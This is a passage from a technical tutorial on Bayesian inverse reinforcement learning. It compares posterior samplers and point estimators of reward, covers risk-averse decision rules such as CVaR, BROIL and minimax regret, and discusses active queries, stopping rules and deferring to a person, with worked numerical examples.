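With one or two unknowns, no sampler is necessary. Fifty values for each of two unknowns require only 2,500 planning problems, and the resulting grid shows every peak. For larger problems, these are reasonable starting points:

| Problem | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred states, known dynamics | ValueWalk | Chains that miss a separate region |
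| A few reward features and many earlier tasks with known rewards | KD-BIRL | Rewards unlike any in the earlier tasks |
| Continuous states with a few dozen measurements | QVIRL, with one long ValueWalk run for comparison | Skewed or multi-peaked posteriors |
| Images | QVIRL, or an ensemble pulled towards prior draws | No reference posterior to compare with |

AVRIL is fast, but its intervals are too unreliable to use. QVIRL took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for everything except the Atari games, so AVRIL's speed is rarely a good reason to choose it.

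The flat directions provide the best check on any of these methods because the correct answer is known in advance. If the prior treats a flat direction as independent of everything else, the posterior variance along it should equal the prior variance. In the example with x and y, the variance of the sum should be 2, but the mean-field Gaussian gives 0.02.

Raising the likelihood to the tenth power, as in the prior-sensitivity report, tests for the opposite error. If the interval for a well-identified quantity hardly narrows, the approximation is not using the evidence, which can happen with QVIRL's loss.

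Samplers for reward functions, like the sampler for dynamics, need a comparison of several chains. The usual statistic, R-hat, is close to 1 when the variation between chains matches the variation within them. The ValueWalk runs on the small grid reached 1.01 or less. For variational methods and ensembles, the equivalent check is to repeat the training with other random seeds and other values of any weight such as λ. It is also useful to build a version of the problem small enough for ValueWalk and compare their intervals with ValueWalk's.

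A final check is to compare the best policy for the posterior mean reward with the demonstrations. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that they can conflict, because the mean includes rewards that explain the expert poorly. For example, if the goal is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, the mean is −1 and the best policy avoids the goal. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss under the posterior, so avoiding the goal is the right decision if the probabilities are right. A conflict with the expert is therefore a reason to examine the samples that cause it and decide whether a reward of −100 is a real possibility or only a product of the prior's tail.

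## When a single estimate is enough

When the analyst knows the dynamics and cares only about expected return, planning with the posterior mean reward leads to the same decision as planning with the whole posterior, so the posterior is needed only to compute that mean. Other point estimates don't require the posterior and usually take far less computation, but each has its own rule for choosing among rewards that explain the expert's behavior equally well.

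### How each estimator chooses a reward

In the earlier two-state example, the rewards are x in A and y in B, and the expert moves to B and stays there. In both states, the expert's action is worth 0.9(y − x) more than the alternative.

A maximum-margin method looks for the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives most clearly. Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm adds up the margins over all states and subtracts a penalty for large rewards. Here it maximises

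1.8(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|)

with both rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1. If the penalty weight λ is below 1.8, the answer is y = 1 and x = −1. If λ is above 1.8, both rewards are zero. The demonstrations do not determine λ.

Exponentiating this formula turns the penalty into a Laplacian prior, exp(−λ|x|) × exp(−λ|y|). This idea underlies Ramachandran and Amir's theorem that the algorithm returns the most probable reward under such a prior. They omit the proof, and the theorem holds only if the total margin is the log-likelihood. The likelihood in their paper instead adds up Q-values and has the bias towards high rewards described earlier.

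*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi and Kim, extends the correspondence to several other methods. It writes the likelihood as exp(βf), where f measures how well a reward fits the demonstrations, and looks for the most probable, or maximum a posteriori (MAP), reward. Maximum entropy corresponds to a uniform prior. Maximum margin planning corresponds to a Gaussian prior, with f equal to the expert's value minus the best achievable value, but only if the method's loss function is left out. That function requires the expert's policy to have a higher value than the alternatives by a set margin. Without it, the MAP reward would be zero everywhere for every expert, because a zero reward makes all policies optimal and has the highest density under a Gaussian centred on zero.

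Now suppose the expert is softmax with known β, and the choices show that y − x is exactly 1. These estimators all fit the data perfectly:

| Estimator | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, search starting at x = y = 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum likelihood, search starting at x = y = 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Most probable reward, standard normal priors | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most probable reward, Laplacian priors | Anything from −1 to 0 | 1 more than in A |
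| Posterior mean, uniform priors from 0 to 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The first two rows differ because, as with ensembles, training leaves the sum of the rewards at its starting value. The starting point therefore acts as an unstated prior. A penalty on large rewards replaces this dependence with a preference for small rewards. If the log contains only the better choices, the likelihood keeps rising as y − x grows, so the penalty or the stopping time also determines the size of that difference.

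The same thing happens in large neural models. Kang shows that adding any constant to all the Q-values in a state leaves the main terms of IQ-Learn's objective unchanged. Only its regulariser, which penalises large rewards, selects one of the resulting reward functions. Kang describes this selection as a preference, not as identification of the true reward.

### Maximum entropy and lucky outcomes

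Maximum-entropy methods look for behaviour that matches the expert's average reward features, such as how often the expert reaches a goal, and is otherwise as random as possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with unlimited data, this is equivalent to maximum likelihood for a softmax expert whose Q-values account for the randomness of later choices. With limited data, the two are equivalent only when the dynamics are deterministic, because otherwise chance in the recorded outcomes also affects the maximum-entropy fit.

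The running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a1 reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and a2 with probability 0.5, β is 1, and the expert picks a1 nine times out of ten. Maximum likelihood matches the choice frequency and estimates the goal's value at 7.7. Maximum entropy matches the number of times the expert reached the goal, so its estimate depends on the outcomes. Seven successes imply that the expert picks a1 two thirds of the time, which puts the goal's value at 2.4. Eight successes, close to the 7.7 expected from the expert's choices, imply that the expert always picks a1, so no finite value fits.

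Larger logs reduce the problem slowly. If the goal is worth 10, the standard error after 1,000 choices is about 0.5 for maximum likelihood and 2.9 for maximum entropy, so maximum entropy needs about 36 times as much data for the same accuracy. An analyst who knows the dynamics has good reason to prefer maximum likelihood in a problem this small. But in larger problems with random transitions, the likelihood can have several local peaks, while the maximum-entropy loss is convex when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical in this case.

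### Why the most probable reward can mislead

The most probable reward is the point where the posterior density is highest, but there may be little probability near that point. Suppose the posterior for an obstacle's reward has 20 per cent of its probability spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and 80 per cent spread evenly between −10 and −2. The density is 1 in the narrow range and 0.1 in the wide one. The most probable reward is therefore close to zero, even though the obstacle is probably harmful and the mean reward is −4.8.

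The mode also depends on the scale. If the goal's value has an exponential posterior with a mean of 10, its most probable value is 0. An analyst who fits the logarithm of the value, as software often does to keep a quantity positive, will find a mode that corresponds to a value of 10 from the same posterior. The mean is 10 in both cases if the analyst averages the value and not its logarithm.

One practical reason to use the mode is that finding it takes less computation than sampling the posterior. Choi and Kim search for it by gradient ascent and reuse planning results for rewards that share an optimal policy. The search may stop at a local maximum, so it needs several starting points.

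### Why the mean reward is enough for planning

As before, the values of all states under a policy π with transition probabilities T_π are

V_π(R) = (I − γT_π)⁻¹R

The inverse matrix does not depend on the reward, so averaging over the posterior gives

E[V_π(R)] = (I − γT_π)⁻¹E[R]

The right-hand side is the value of π under the mean reward. The policy with the highest expected value is therefore the optimal policy for the mean reward. It also minimises the expected loss relative to someone who knows the true reward, because that person's value does not depend on the analyst's policy.

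Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for a family of ways to combine the losses across starting states, but their argument covers only sums and averages. Suppose there are two starting states and two equally likely reward functions, and the losses are combined by taking the larger one. Action a has a loss only under the first reward function, 0.98 in the first state and 1 in the second. Action b has a loss only under the second reward function, 1 in the first state and 0.98 in the second. The optimal policy for the mean reward chooses a in the first state and b in the second, so its larger loss is 0.98 under either reward function. Choosing a in both states gives a larger loss of 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second, which averages 0.5.

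Choi and Kim object to the mean because it can conflict with the demonstrations. Their example has five states in a row and a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 elsewhere, so the first action is better in every state. They infer the two non-zero rewards from optimal choices in every state. The most probable reward leads to the optimal policy, but the mean reward leads to the wrong action in the first state.

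The priors explain much of this result. Moving right from the first state is optimal only if the last state's reward is at least 3.9 times the first state's. Choi and Kim used normal priors that peak at the true rewards, with a standard deviation of 1, but restricted both rewards to between 0 and 1. This restriction makes the priors almost flat and moves their means to 0.47 and 0.54. The prior mode was therefore already at the true rewards, while the prior mean was far from any rewards that would explain the expert's behavior.

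The softmax likelihood also allows for mistakes by the expert. If the analyst knows that the expert is optimal, the rewards consistent with the expert's choices form a convex region, so their mean is consistent with those choices too. With uniform priors, the mean reward over that region is 0.09 for the first state and 0.67 for the last, which gives the right policy. When the mean contradicts an expert whom the analyst trusts completely, the choice model needs to rule out mistakes.

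### Why the mean dynamics are not enough

Value is not linear in the dynamics. Consider a state that pays 1 per step and continues with probability p. With a discount factor of 0.95 it is worth

1 / (1 − 0.95p)

If p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the state is worth 1 or 20, so its expected value is 10.5. An agent that plans with the mean, p = 0.5, values the state at only 1.9. It would therefore take a safe alternative worth 5 and give up more than half of the expected return.

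The error arises because the same unknown probability applies at every step. If the state continues once, it is certain to continue again, but the mean model treats every step as a new coin toss. In the running example, p2 matters only once, so its mean is enough. The mean dynamics are also enough when an episode uses several independent unknown probabilities once each. Conditioning on the expert's choices can make them dependent. In the earlier example with a halfway point, the constraint kept pq at or below 0.731. With uniform priors, the mean of pq is then 0.226, while the product of the means is 0.233. The difference is small because that example has no loop.

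A point estimate of the dynamics can still do well when the logged data cover most of what matters, as the quadratic programme did on the intensive-care data. But no general theorem justifies replacing uncertain dynamics with their mean.

Even when only the reward is uncertain, a risk-averse planner needs more than the mean, because a reward that is certain to be 0 has the same mean as one that is equally likely to be 10 or −10. The mean also doesn't help in choosing what to ask next. In the example above, a single observation would reveal whether p is 0 or 1, but it would add no information about p if p were already known to be 0.5.

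### Using the mean reward in a new environment

The posterior-mean theorem holds even when the new environment doesn't resemble the demonstrated one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) extends it to new dynamics, a new discount factor and a limit on costs. The analyst has to average the rewards before planning in the new environment. Averaging the old policies or Q-values doesn't work, because they depend on the old dynamics. If the reward depends on the next state, the analyst needs the mean reward for every possible transition, including those that were impossible during the demonstrations.

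The prior's effect on the mean reward now matters, because potential shaping can change which policy is best in a new environment, though not in the demonstrated one. Suppose B gains an exit that gives a reward of 7 and ends the task, while staying in B forever is worth 10y. The demonstrations still show only that y − x is 1. As before, independent standard normal priors give y a mean of 0.5, so staying is worth 5 and the agent should leave. If the analyst was instead nearly sure beforehand that x is 0, the mean of y is 0.99, so staying is worth 9.9 and the agent should stay. Each decision is right given its prior, but someone who sees only a single reward function can't tell that the decision depended on the prior.

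### Averages with a closed form

Lazzati and Metelli looked for a prior to use when the analyst has no opinion about the reward. They prove that giving equal density to all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others before the analyst sees any demonstrations. They instead limit the values of the states and the disadvantages of the worse actions, and give equal density to every reward within those limits. Under this prior, every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal in the demonstrated environment. For the two kinds of softmax expert, the corresponding priors treat all policies equally if they give every action at least a chosen minimum probability.

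The average over the part of this set that explains the expert, which they call the reward centroid, has a simple formula. For a softmax expert with ordinary Q-values, every reward that fits follows a variant of Cao and colleagues' formula:

R(s, a) = v(s) − γΣT(s′ | s, a)v(s′) + (1/β) log[π(a | s) / max π(a′ | s)]

The prior is symmetric around v = 0, so the terms with v average to zero and only the logarithm remains. Rescaling removes β. The centroids are:

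| Assumed expert | Centroid for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others; 1 divided by the number of actions in unvisited states |
| Softmax, ordinary Q-values | log[π(a given s) / highest action probability in s] |
| Softmax, Q-values that account for later randomness | log π(a given s) |

The two softmax formulas apply when the expert visits every state. None of the three formulas requires sampling or even a model of the dynamics. Planning with any of the resulting estimates in the demonstrated environment gives a policy that is optimal for the expert's true reward, provided the expert is of the assumed type.

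In a new environment, using a centroid can amount to copying the expert. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the expert has visited every state and there are no cost limits, the first two centroids make it optimal to repeat the expert's usual action under any new dynamics. When the controls in A are swapped in the two-state example, the centroid for a softmax expert with β = 1 still gives 0 for "switch" in A and −0.9 for "stay". The agent therefore never reaches B, just as with the shaped reward, and misses a total reward of 9.

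Their simulations show the same tendency. On a ten-by-ten grid, one expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. In the new environment, the arrow controls were reversed, and in some tests parts of the grid were off limits. The centroids produced policies similar to those that match how often the expert took each action in each state, except that the centroids weight all visited states equally. The simulations do not measure how much reward these policies would have earned the expert. If the expert was moving right to reach a particular place, repeating the "right" command in the new environment would lead away from it.

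The prior's even treatment of policies may not carry over to a new environment either. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, a possible choice of limits makes one policy twice as likely as another to be optimal in the new environment. The centroid is therefore a sensible default if the analyst believes the expert's reward depends on the actions themselves. An analyst who believes it depends on places or outcomes should put that belief in the prior.

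### How quickly point estimates improve

Choi and Kim measured errors in the reward separately from the quality of the resulting policy. They compared methods on 24-by-24 grids with 36 unknown reward weights, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps. The table shows averages over ten data sets.

| Method | Distance from true weights | Value lost by the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 6.05 | 0.33 |
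| Maximum margin planning | 0.85 | 10.74 |
| Most probable reward, uniform prior | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Most probable reward, true Gaussian prior | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Posterior mean, true Gaussian prior | 0.86 | 2.21 |

Setting every weight to zero would give a distance of about 1.9. Two of the methods estimated the weights less accurately than this, yet found nearly optimal policies. Maximum margin planning estimated the weights more accurately than this but did not find nearly optimal policies.

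The posterior mean's loss of 2.21 is consistent with the theorem. The exact posterior mean has the lowest possible average loss when the prior and likelihood are right, so the gap must come from the likelihood, the sampler or chance. The likelihood is a plausible cause because the simulated expert acted optimally instead of following a softmax policy.

Recent theory gives the rates at which both kinds of error shrink. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that for maximum entropy with known reward features, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's behaviour and the learned behaviour falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees gave only 1/√n. With deterministic dynamics and a correct model, the average divergence in large samples is about d/(2n), where d is the number of reward weights. For 10 weights and 1,000 demonstrations, this is 0.005,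 which means the probability of any event during a demonstration would be off by at most about 5 percentage points on average.

Their 1/n result for the reward, mentioned earlier, weights each direction of error by its effect on behaviour. They show that this weighted error and the divergence are equivalent up to constant factors, so this is another result about behaviour. The unweighted error can be much larger. In the running example with p2 = 0.5, β = 1 and 1,000 choices, the maximum likelihood estimate has a standard error of 0.5 if the goal is worth 10 and 1.9 if it is worth 20, while the expected divergence per choice is about 0.0005 in both cases. The standard error is larger for the more valuable goal because the expert chooses more consistently, and consistent choices contain little information about the goal's exact value.

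Learning a reward may bring no statistical advantage to someone who only wants to imitate the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that directly copying the policy achieves the same rate when the policy has a simple form with d parameters. Learning a reward has the advantage when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated.

Guarantees for the reward itself need further assumptions. Kang describes an estimator, GLADIUS, that requires the analyst to know the reward of one action in every state. The part of its average Q-value error due to limited data falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions, so halving it takes four times as much data. For an older offline maximum-likelihood method, Kang reports a bound on the squared reward error that falls in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error itself under that bound takes 16 times as much data. Both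 results are upper bounds under different assumptions, so they don't show which method is more accurate. If the rewards the analyst supplies are wrong, GLADIUS converges just as quickly to a shaped version of the true reward.

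## Choosing actions and further demonstrations under the posterior

Planning with the mean reward maximises expected return, but it treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 the same as a certain loss of 10. An analyst who cares about the difference needs another rule for choosing a policy. If every available policy is too risky, the analyst must also decide what to ask the expert next.

### Four decision rules

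Let J(π, R) be the expected return of policy π under reward function R, and let J*(R) be the highest expected return of any policy under R.

| Rule | Choose the policy π with |
|---|---|
| Expected return | the largest E[J(π, R)] |
| CVaR | the largest average of J(π, R) over the worst fraction q of the posterior |
| Worst case | the largest min J(π, R) |
| Minimax regret | the smallest max [J*(R) − J(π, R)] |

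The first two rules average over the posterior. The last two take the minimum and maximum over the feasible set, so they need no prior.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal worth 10. A detour crosses six paved squares, and a shortcut crosses two paved squares and one of grass. Each paved square subtracts 1 from the return, without discounting. The expert never went near the grass, which may subtract 0, 3 or 7, with posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The shortcut then returns 8, 5 or 1, and the detour always returns 4.

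| Quantity | Shortcut | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 6.4 | 4 | Shortcut |
| CVaR, worst 20 per cent | 3 | 4 | Detour |
| Worst return | 1 | 4 | Detour |
| Largest regret | 3 | 4 | Shortcut |

The CVaR choice switches to the shortcut when q passes 40 per cent. Minimax regret selects the shortcut because avoiding harmless grass would lose 4, while crossing the worst grass would lose only 3. If the probabilities were reversed, the shortcut's expected return would fall to 2.9 and the first rule would switch to the detour, but minimax regret would still select the shortcut. Randomising reduces the largest regret further. A robot that takes the shortcut 57 per cent of the time has an expected regret of at most 1.7, however harmful the grass is.

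The rules without a prior still need limits on the reward. If the grass penalty could be as high as 20, the shortcut's largest regret would be 16 and the choice would change. With no limit on the penalty, that regret would be infinite.

### Balancing the average and the worst cases

Earlier methods usually planned for the mean reward, the most probable reward or the worst feasible one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced a method called BROIL that maximises

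λ E[J(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR[J(π, R)]

where λ runs from 0, for complete caution, to 1, for expected return alone. With the worst fifth as the tail, the shortcut scores 6.4λ + 3(1 − λ), so it beats the detour when λ exceeds 0.29.

The method is fast because J(π, R) is a weighted sum of rewards, in which the weights are the discounted numbers of visits to each state and action. CVaR also has a convenient form:

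CVaR = max over σ of (σ − E[max(0, σ − J)]/q)

For the shortcut, the best σ is 5, which gives 5 − (0.1 × 4)/0.2 = 3. A linear program can search over the visits and σ together. On a laptop, it solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the approach to continuous states and actions.

In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace ageing machine parts. Leaving old parts in place cost little on average but occasionally caused very large losses. The policy optimised for the mean reward never replaced any parts. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and chose at random whether to replace them in two of the states for younger machines.

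The return can be the wrong quantity to be cautious about. Suppose both routes also have a 20 per cent chance of incurring the same fee of 20, so that the worst fifth of the posterior consists of exactly the samples with the fee. The shortcut returns an average of −13.6 over those samples and the detour −16, so CVaR now favours the shortcut, even though the fee doesn't affect which route is better. Flat directions such as an added constant have the same effect, because they raise or lower every policy's return together.

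The remedy is to apply CVaR to the difference in return between a policy and a baseline, which Brown and colleagues offer as a second version of BROIL. Compared with the detour, the shortcut gains 4, gains 1 or loses 3. Its CVaR is −1 with or without the fee, so the cautious choice is the detour. In a gridworld where the demonstration avoided red squares, the fully cautious policy based on return took a shortcut through red because ordinary squares might be penalized too. The fully cautious policy based on the difference from the demonstration avoided red entirely.

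### What caution achieved in the gridworlds

Brown and colleagues evaluated policies by their returns over the same posterior that BROIL uses for optimisation. This shows that the optimisation works, but not that caution helps under the true reward. Bajgar and colleagues' tests of QVIRL on 100 gridworlds provide some evidence on whether it does. Each method produced one policy for the mean reward under its own posterior and one that maximised CVaR over the worst tenth of that posterior. The last two columns of the table use ValueWalk's posterior for every policy.

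| Policy | True return | Posterior mean return | Return in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean reward | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

The scale is the same as before and depends on the true reward, so averages over other rewards can exceed 100.

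With ValueWalk's posterior, the cautious CVaR policy raised the worst-tenth return by 2.2 but lowered the mean return by 4.4. Some gain in the worst-tenth return was almost certain, because the CVaR policy maximises it under the same posterior, so the small size of the gain is notable. For QVIRL, the gain of 0.7 was well within the standard errors of 3 to 4, while the mean return fell by almost 17. A CVaR policy depends on the tails of the posterior, which QVIRL approximates less accurately, so it makes sense to check the tails before using such a policy. AVRIL's policy improved greatly with caution but remained far worse than the others.

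The optimal policy scores badly under the posterior because the expert visited at most 25 of the 64 states, and the posterior gives substantial probability to negative rewards in the unvisited ones. The optimal policy crosses unvisited states when their true rewards are good, but nobody could learn those rewards from the demonstrations. Similarly, if the grass is harmless, the shortcut is the best route, but its CVaR is still below the detour's. A low posterior score means that the demonstrations don't show a policy to be safe, though it may still be the best one.

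### Worst-case answers without a prior

An analyst who cannot justify a prior can still make a decision using the feasible set. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) define a loss for each use of the reward and choose the answer that minimizes the largest loss over the feasible set. For planning, the loss is the regret, so the rule is minimax regret. The largest loss for the chosen answer measures how uninformative the data are for that use. If this loss is more than the analyst can tolerate, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee.

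The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return, m and M, that any feasible reward allows, and reports their midpoint. The error is then at most (M − m)/2. In a small driving problem with six pieces of feedback, the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL reported 0.2 with a maximum error of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward, as many methods do, could have produced an error as large as 1.64.

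The range includes zero, so the feedback did not determine which policy was better. In a choice between two policies, the first has the smaller worst-case regret if the midpoint is positive. For the shortcut and the detour, m is −3 and M is 4, so the midpoint is 0.5 and the shortcut has the smaller worst-case regret.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

All these rules assume that the agent can observe what the expert observed. A person picking fruit can feel whether it is ripe, but a robot with only a camera may need to turn the fruit to see the other side, which the person never demonstrates. This difference is called the imitation gap.

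Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, illustrate the imitation gap with two doors. Behind one is gold, with a reward of 10, and behind the other is a tiger, with a reward of −100. The expert knows where the gold is and opens that door without listening. The agent doesn't know, but can listen for the tiger, which has a reward of −1. An imitator sees experts open each door half the time and does the same, for an expected return of −45γ, where γ is the discount factor. An agent with perfect hearing that listens first gets 10γ − 1. When γ is 0.95, these returns are −42.8 and 8.5.

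A reward posterior lets the agent learn what the expert wants and then make its own plan for getting it. The method infers the reward while allowing for each expert's hidden information, then finds a policy for an agent that updates its beliefs about the doors as it acts. Ignoring the hidden information can distort the inferred reward. In another test, experts took a worse route only when a better one was closed, and a method that ignored the closures learned a reward that led to poorer behaviour.

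Because no expert ever listens, the analyst cannot infer the reward for listening from the demonstrations and has to supply a prior for it. Vuorio and colleagues express this reward as k times the largest possible reward and put a prior on k. The agent never observes rewards and maximises expected return, so only the prior's mean affects its behaviour. When the mean was low, agents listened too little. As it approached 1, they listened longer and found the gold more often, but at exactly 1 they never opened a door.

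A rough prior is enough in this example. With perfect hearing, listening once beats guessing as long as the penalty for listening is less than about 52. The method also requires a list of states where exploring is allowed, a distribution over the hidden circumstances and a simulator. The agent had the exact rule for updating its beliefs in the experiments, but it would have to learn that rule in a real application.

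### Choosing where to ask for the next demonstration

Active inverse reinforcement learning lets the learner choose the situation in which the expert acts next. One criterion is expected information gain:

E[log p(τ | R, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀, D)]

Here τ is the demonstration that would follow from starting in state s₀, and the average is over rewards drawn from the posterior and the demonstrations each reward predicts. In the running example with p2 = 0.5 and β = 1, suppose the goal is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. One choice by the expert provides 0.69 bits of information, out of a possible 1. If the goal is instead equally likely to be worth 10 or 20, one choice provides only 0.02 bits, because the expert nearly always picks a1 at either value.

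An expert's action can be hard to predict and still reveal nothing about the goal. If p2 were 0.8, for example, the two actions would be equally good and the expert would be equally likely to choose either. A 2023 method by Kweon and colleagues queries states where the expert's action is hard to predict. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a grid with an inescapable "jail" where every action has the same effect. The method queried the jail every time and never learned anything useful, while methods based on information gain found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

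Information about the reward also doesn't always help the agent act, since it may reveal exactly how bad an action is when the agent already avoids it. Brown and colleagues therefore proposed in 2018 to query the state where the agent's regret has the highest value at risk, which is the level that regret exceeds with only a small probability, such as 5 per cent. However, the regret may come from a decision several steps later, where a query would have been more informative.

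Bajgar and colleagues combine the two ideas in a criterion called PAC-EIG. The aim is a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For every state and alternative action, PAC-EIG classifies the loss from the agent's current choice as zero, below ε(1 − γ), or at least ε(1 − γ). This threshold is used because a loss of ε(1 − γ) at every step adds up to ε. PAC-EIG then chooses the query expected to provide the most information about these classes.

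They prove that until the policy meets the target, some query always provides at least a fixed amount of information. Since the initial uncertainty is finite, the expected number of queries is finite. This is the first such guarantee for experts who make mistakes, but the bound is extremely loose. It is about 1.5 trillion queries for 100 states, four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1.

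In practice, far fewer queries were needed. On ten-by-ten grids with two starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the agent visits it met the target with ε = δ = 0.1 after 50 single-action queries. Plain PAC-EIG, the version covered by the theorem, did about as well on these grids as reward information gain and value at risk, so the improvement came from the weighting. On eight-by-eight grids where the agent could start anywhere, value at risk roughly matched the information-based criteria.

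The posterior used to choose queries limits how useful they can be. When Bajgar and colleagues used reward information gain to choose up to 30 queries, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, but AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. This fits the earlier finding that AVRIL's variance hardly responds to the number of demonstrations. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL did much better with either information gain or value at risk than with random queries.

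### Queries that break a flat direction

None of these criteria can remove a flat direction if the only possible queries are starting states in the same environment. Any demonstration from these states is equally probable at every point along the flat direction, so its information gain there is zero. These queries reduce only the error from limited data.

In the two-state example with standard normal priors, B's reward y has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 even after unlimited demonstrations. If the expert is then offered the earlier exit from B, which pays 7 and ends the task, an optimal expert leaves if y is below 0.7 and stays if it is above. Observing the expert leave once lowers the variance of y to 0.21.

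In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose the next environment by finding, for each candidate, the policy with the lowest expected regret under the posterior, then selecting the candidate where that regret is highest. In the original two-state environment this regret is zero, because the same policy is best for every posterior sample. It is 1.9 in the version with the exit, so the rule selects that version. Their example is a maze with three possible goals. An expert in one fixed maze always walks to the nearest goal, so the other goals remain unknown until the walls move.

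*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead selects the environment that provides the most information in reward directions where earlier demonstrations provided little. It proves that the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The second comes from reward directions that none of the available environments reveal, so only a wider choice of environments can reduce it.

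With 100 random mazes available, 20 well-chosen demonstrations worked as well as 100 demonstrations collected by cycling through the mazes. The benefit depends on how much the environments differ, and choosing among them made no difference when they all revealed the same directions. The method often picked mazes with every goal walled off, where the expert's aimless wandering showed that all the reachable squares were equally good. A regret-based rule would skip such mazes, because no policy can do badly there. All these tests used small environments and experts with a known β.

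A different kind of query, such as a trial of a2 in the running example, can also work, but its expected answer has to change along the flat direction. For instance, asking people to compare two equally long recordings cannot reveal a constant added to every reward.

### When to stop asking and when to defer

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stopping rule based on normalised regret:

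[J*(R) − J(π, R)] / [J*(R) − J(random policy, R)]

A normalized regret of 0.1 means that the policy loses a tenth of what a random policy would lose. The learner stops asking for demonstrations when the 95 per cent value at risk of this regret is below a chosen threshold. To allow for the limited number of posterior samples, the rule uses a value slightly above the sample's 95th percentile. With 1,000 samples, it takes roughly the 962nd smallest regret instead of the 950th. This correction assumes independent samples, so it should be calculated from the sampler's effective sample size.

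In simulated gridworld and driving tasks, the stopping rule was almost always right about whether the policy was good enough. Waiting until the policy stopped changing was much less reliable, because several similar demonstrations in a row can leave a bad policy unchanged. Choosing queries by value at risk reduced the number of states the expert had to demonstrate by about 13 per cent. In a study with 11 people, the rule ended the demonstrations after participants had covered 22 per cent of the gridworld's states, compared with 45 and 64 per cent for two simpler rules. Participants' ratings of the resulting policies did not differ significantly between the rules. The rewards in these tasks depended on a few known features, so fewer flat directions were possible than in most real problems.

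The stopping rule should use regret on the task the agent will actually face. In the running example with a1 unavailable, a uniform prior and p2 limited to 0.69, the action that works half the time is the better choice on average, and the 95 per cent value at risk of its regret is 1.5. Another thousand choices of a1 would not change this figure. Ten recorded attempts at a2 with two successes would lower the probability that p2 exceeds 0.5 to 3 per cent and the value at risk to zero. If the bound stops falling while it is still above the threshold, the agent should switch to a different kind of query.

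If no practical query lowers the bound, the agent can hand the decision to a person. Perfect information is worth, on average, at most the expected regret of the best available policy. For the shortcut, this is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so an agent that cares only about expected return shouldn't interrupt anyone whose time is worth more than that. A cautious agent might still ask, since the shortcut could lose 3.

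If the posterior is too narrow, this calculation will make every question look worthless. A safer approach is to repeat it with each prior and choice model the analyst considers defensible, and to defer to the person when the recommended actions differ and the possible loss is serious. Asking or deferring helps only if the person knows something the agent doesn't. A clinician can say how much a side effect matters to patients, but if nobody has ever given a particular drug in that situation, the clinician's estimate of its effect is another prior.

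## Testing whether the posterior's width can be trusted

A posterior that is too narrow makes caution and further questions look unnecessary, so the analyst should test its width before acting on it. Each of the five checks below misses errors that another would find. They begin with simulated data, where the analyst knows the true model, and end with new tasks.

### Recovering known models

The first step is to choose a model, simulate an expert's demonstrations from it and compute the posterior. In the running example with p2 = 0.5, β = 1 and a goal worth 10, the estimate of the goal's value from 1,000 simulated choices should be within about 1 of the truth 95 per cent of the time. An implementation that omits the softmax normaliser would push the estimate to the top of its allowed range. It is better to repeat the test with several true values, because an error of sign or scale may not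 show at a single value.

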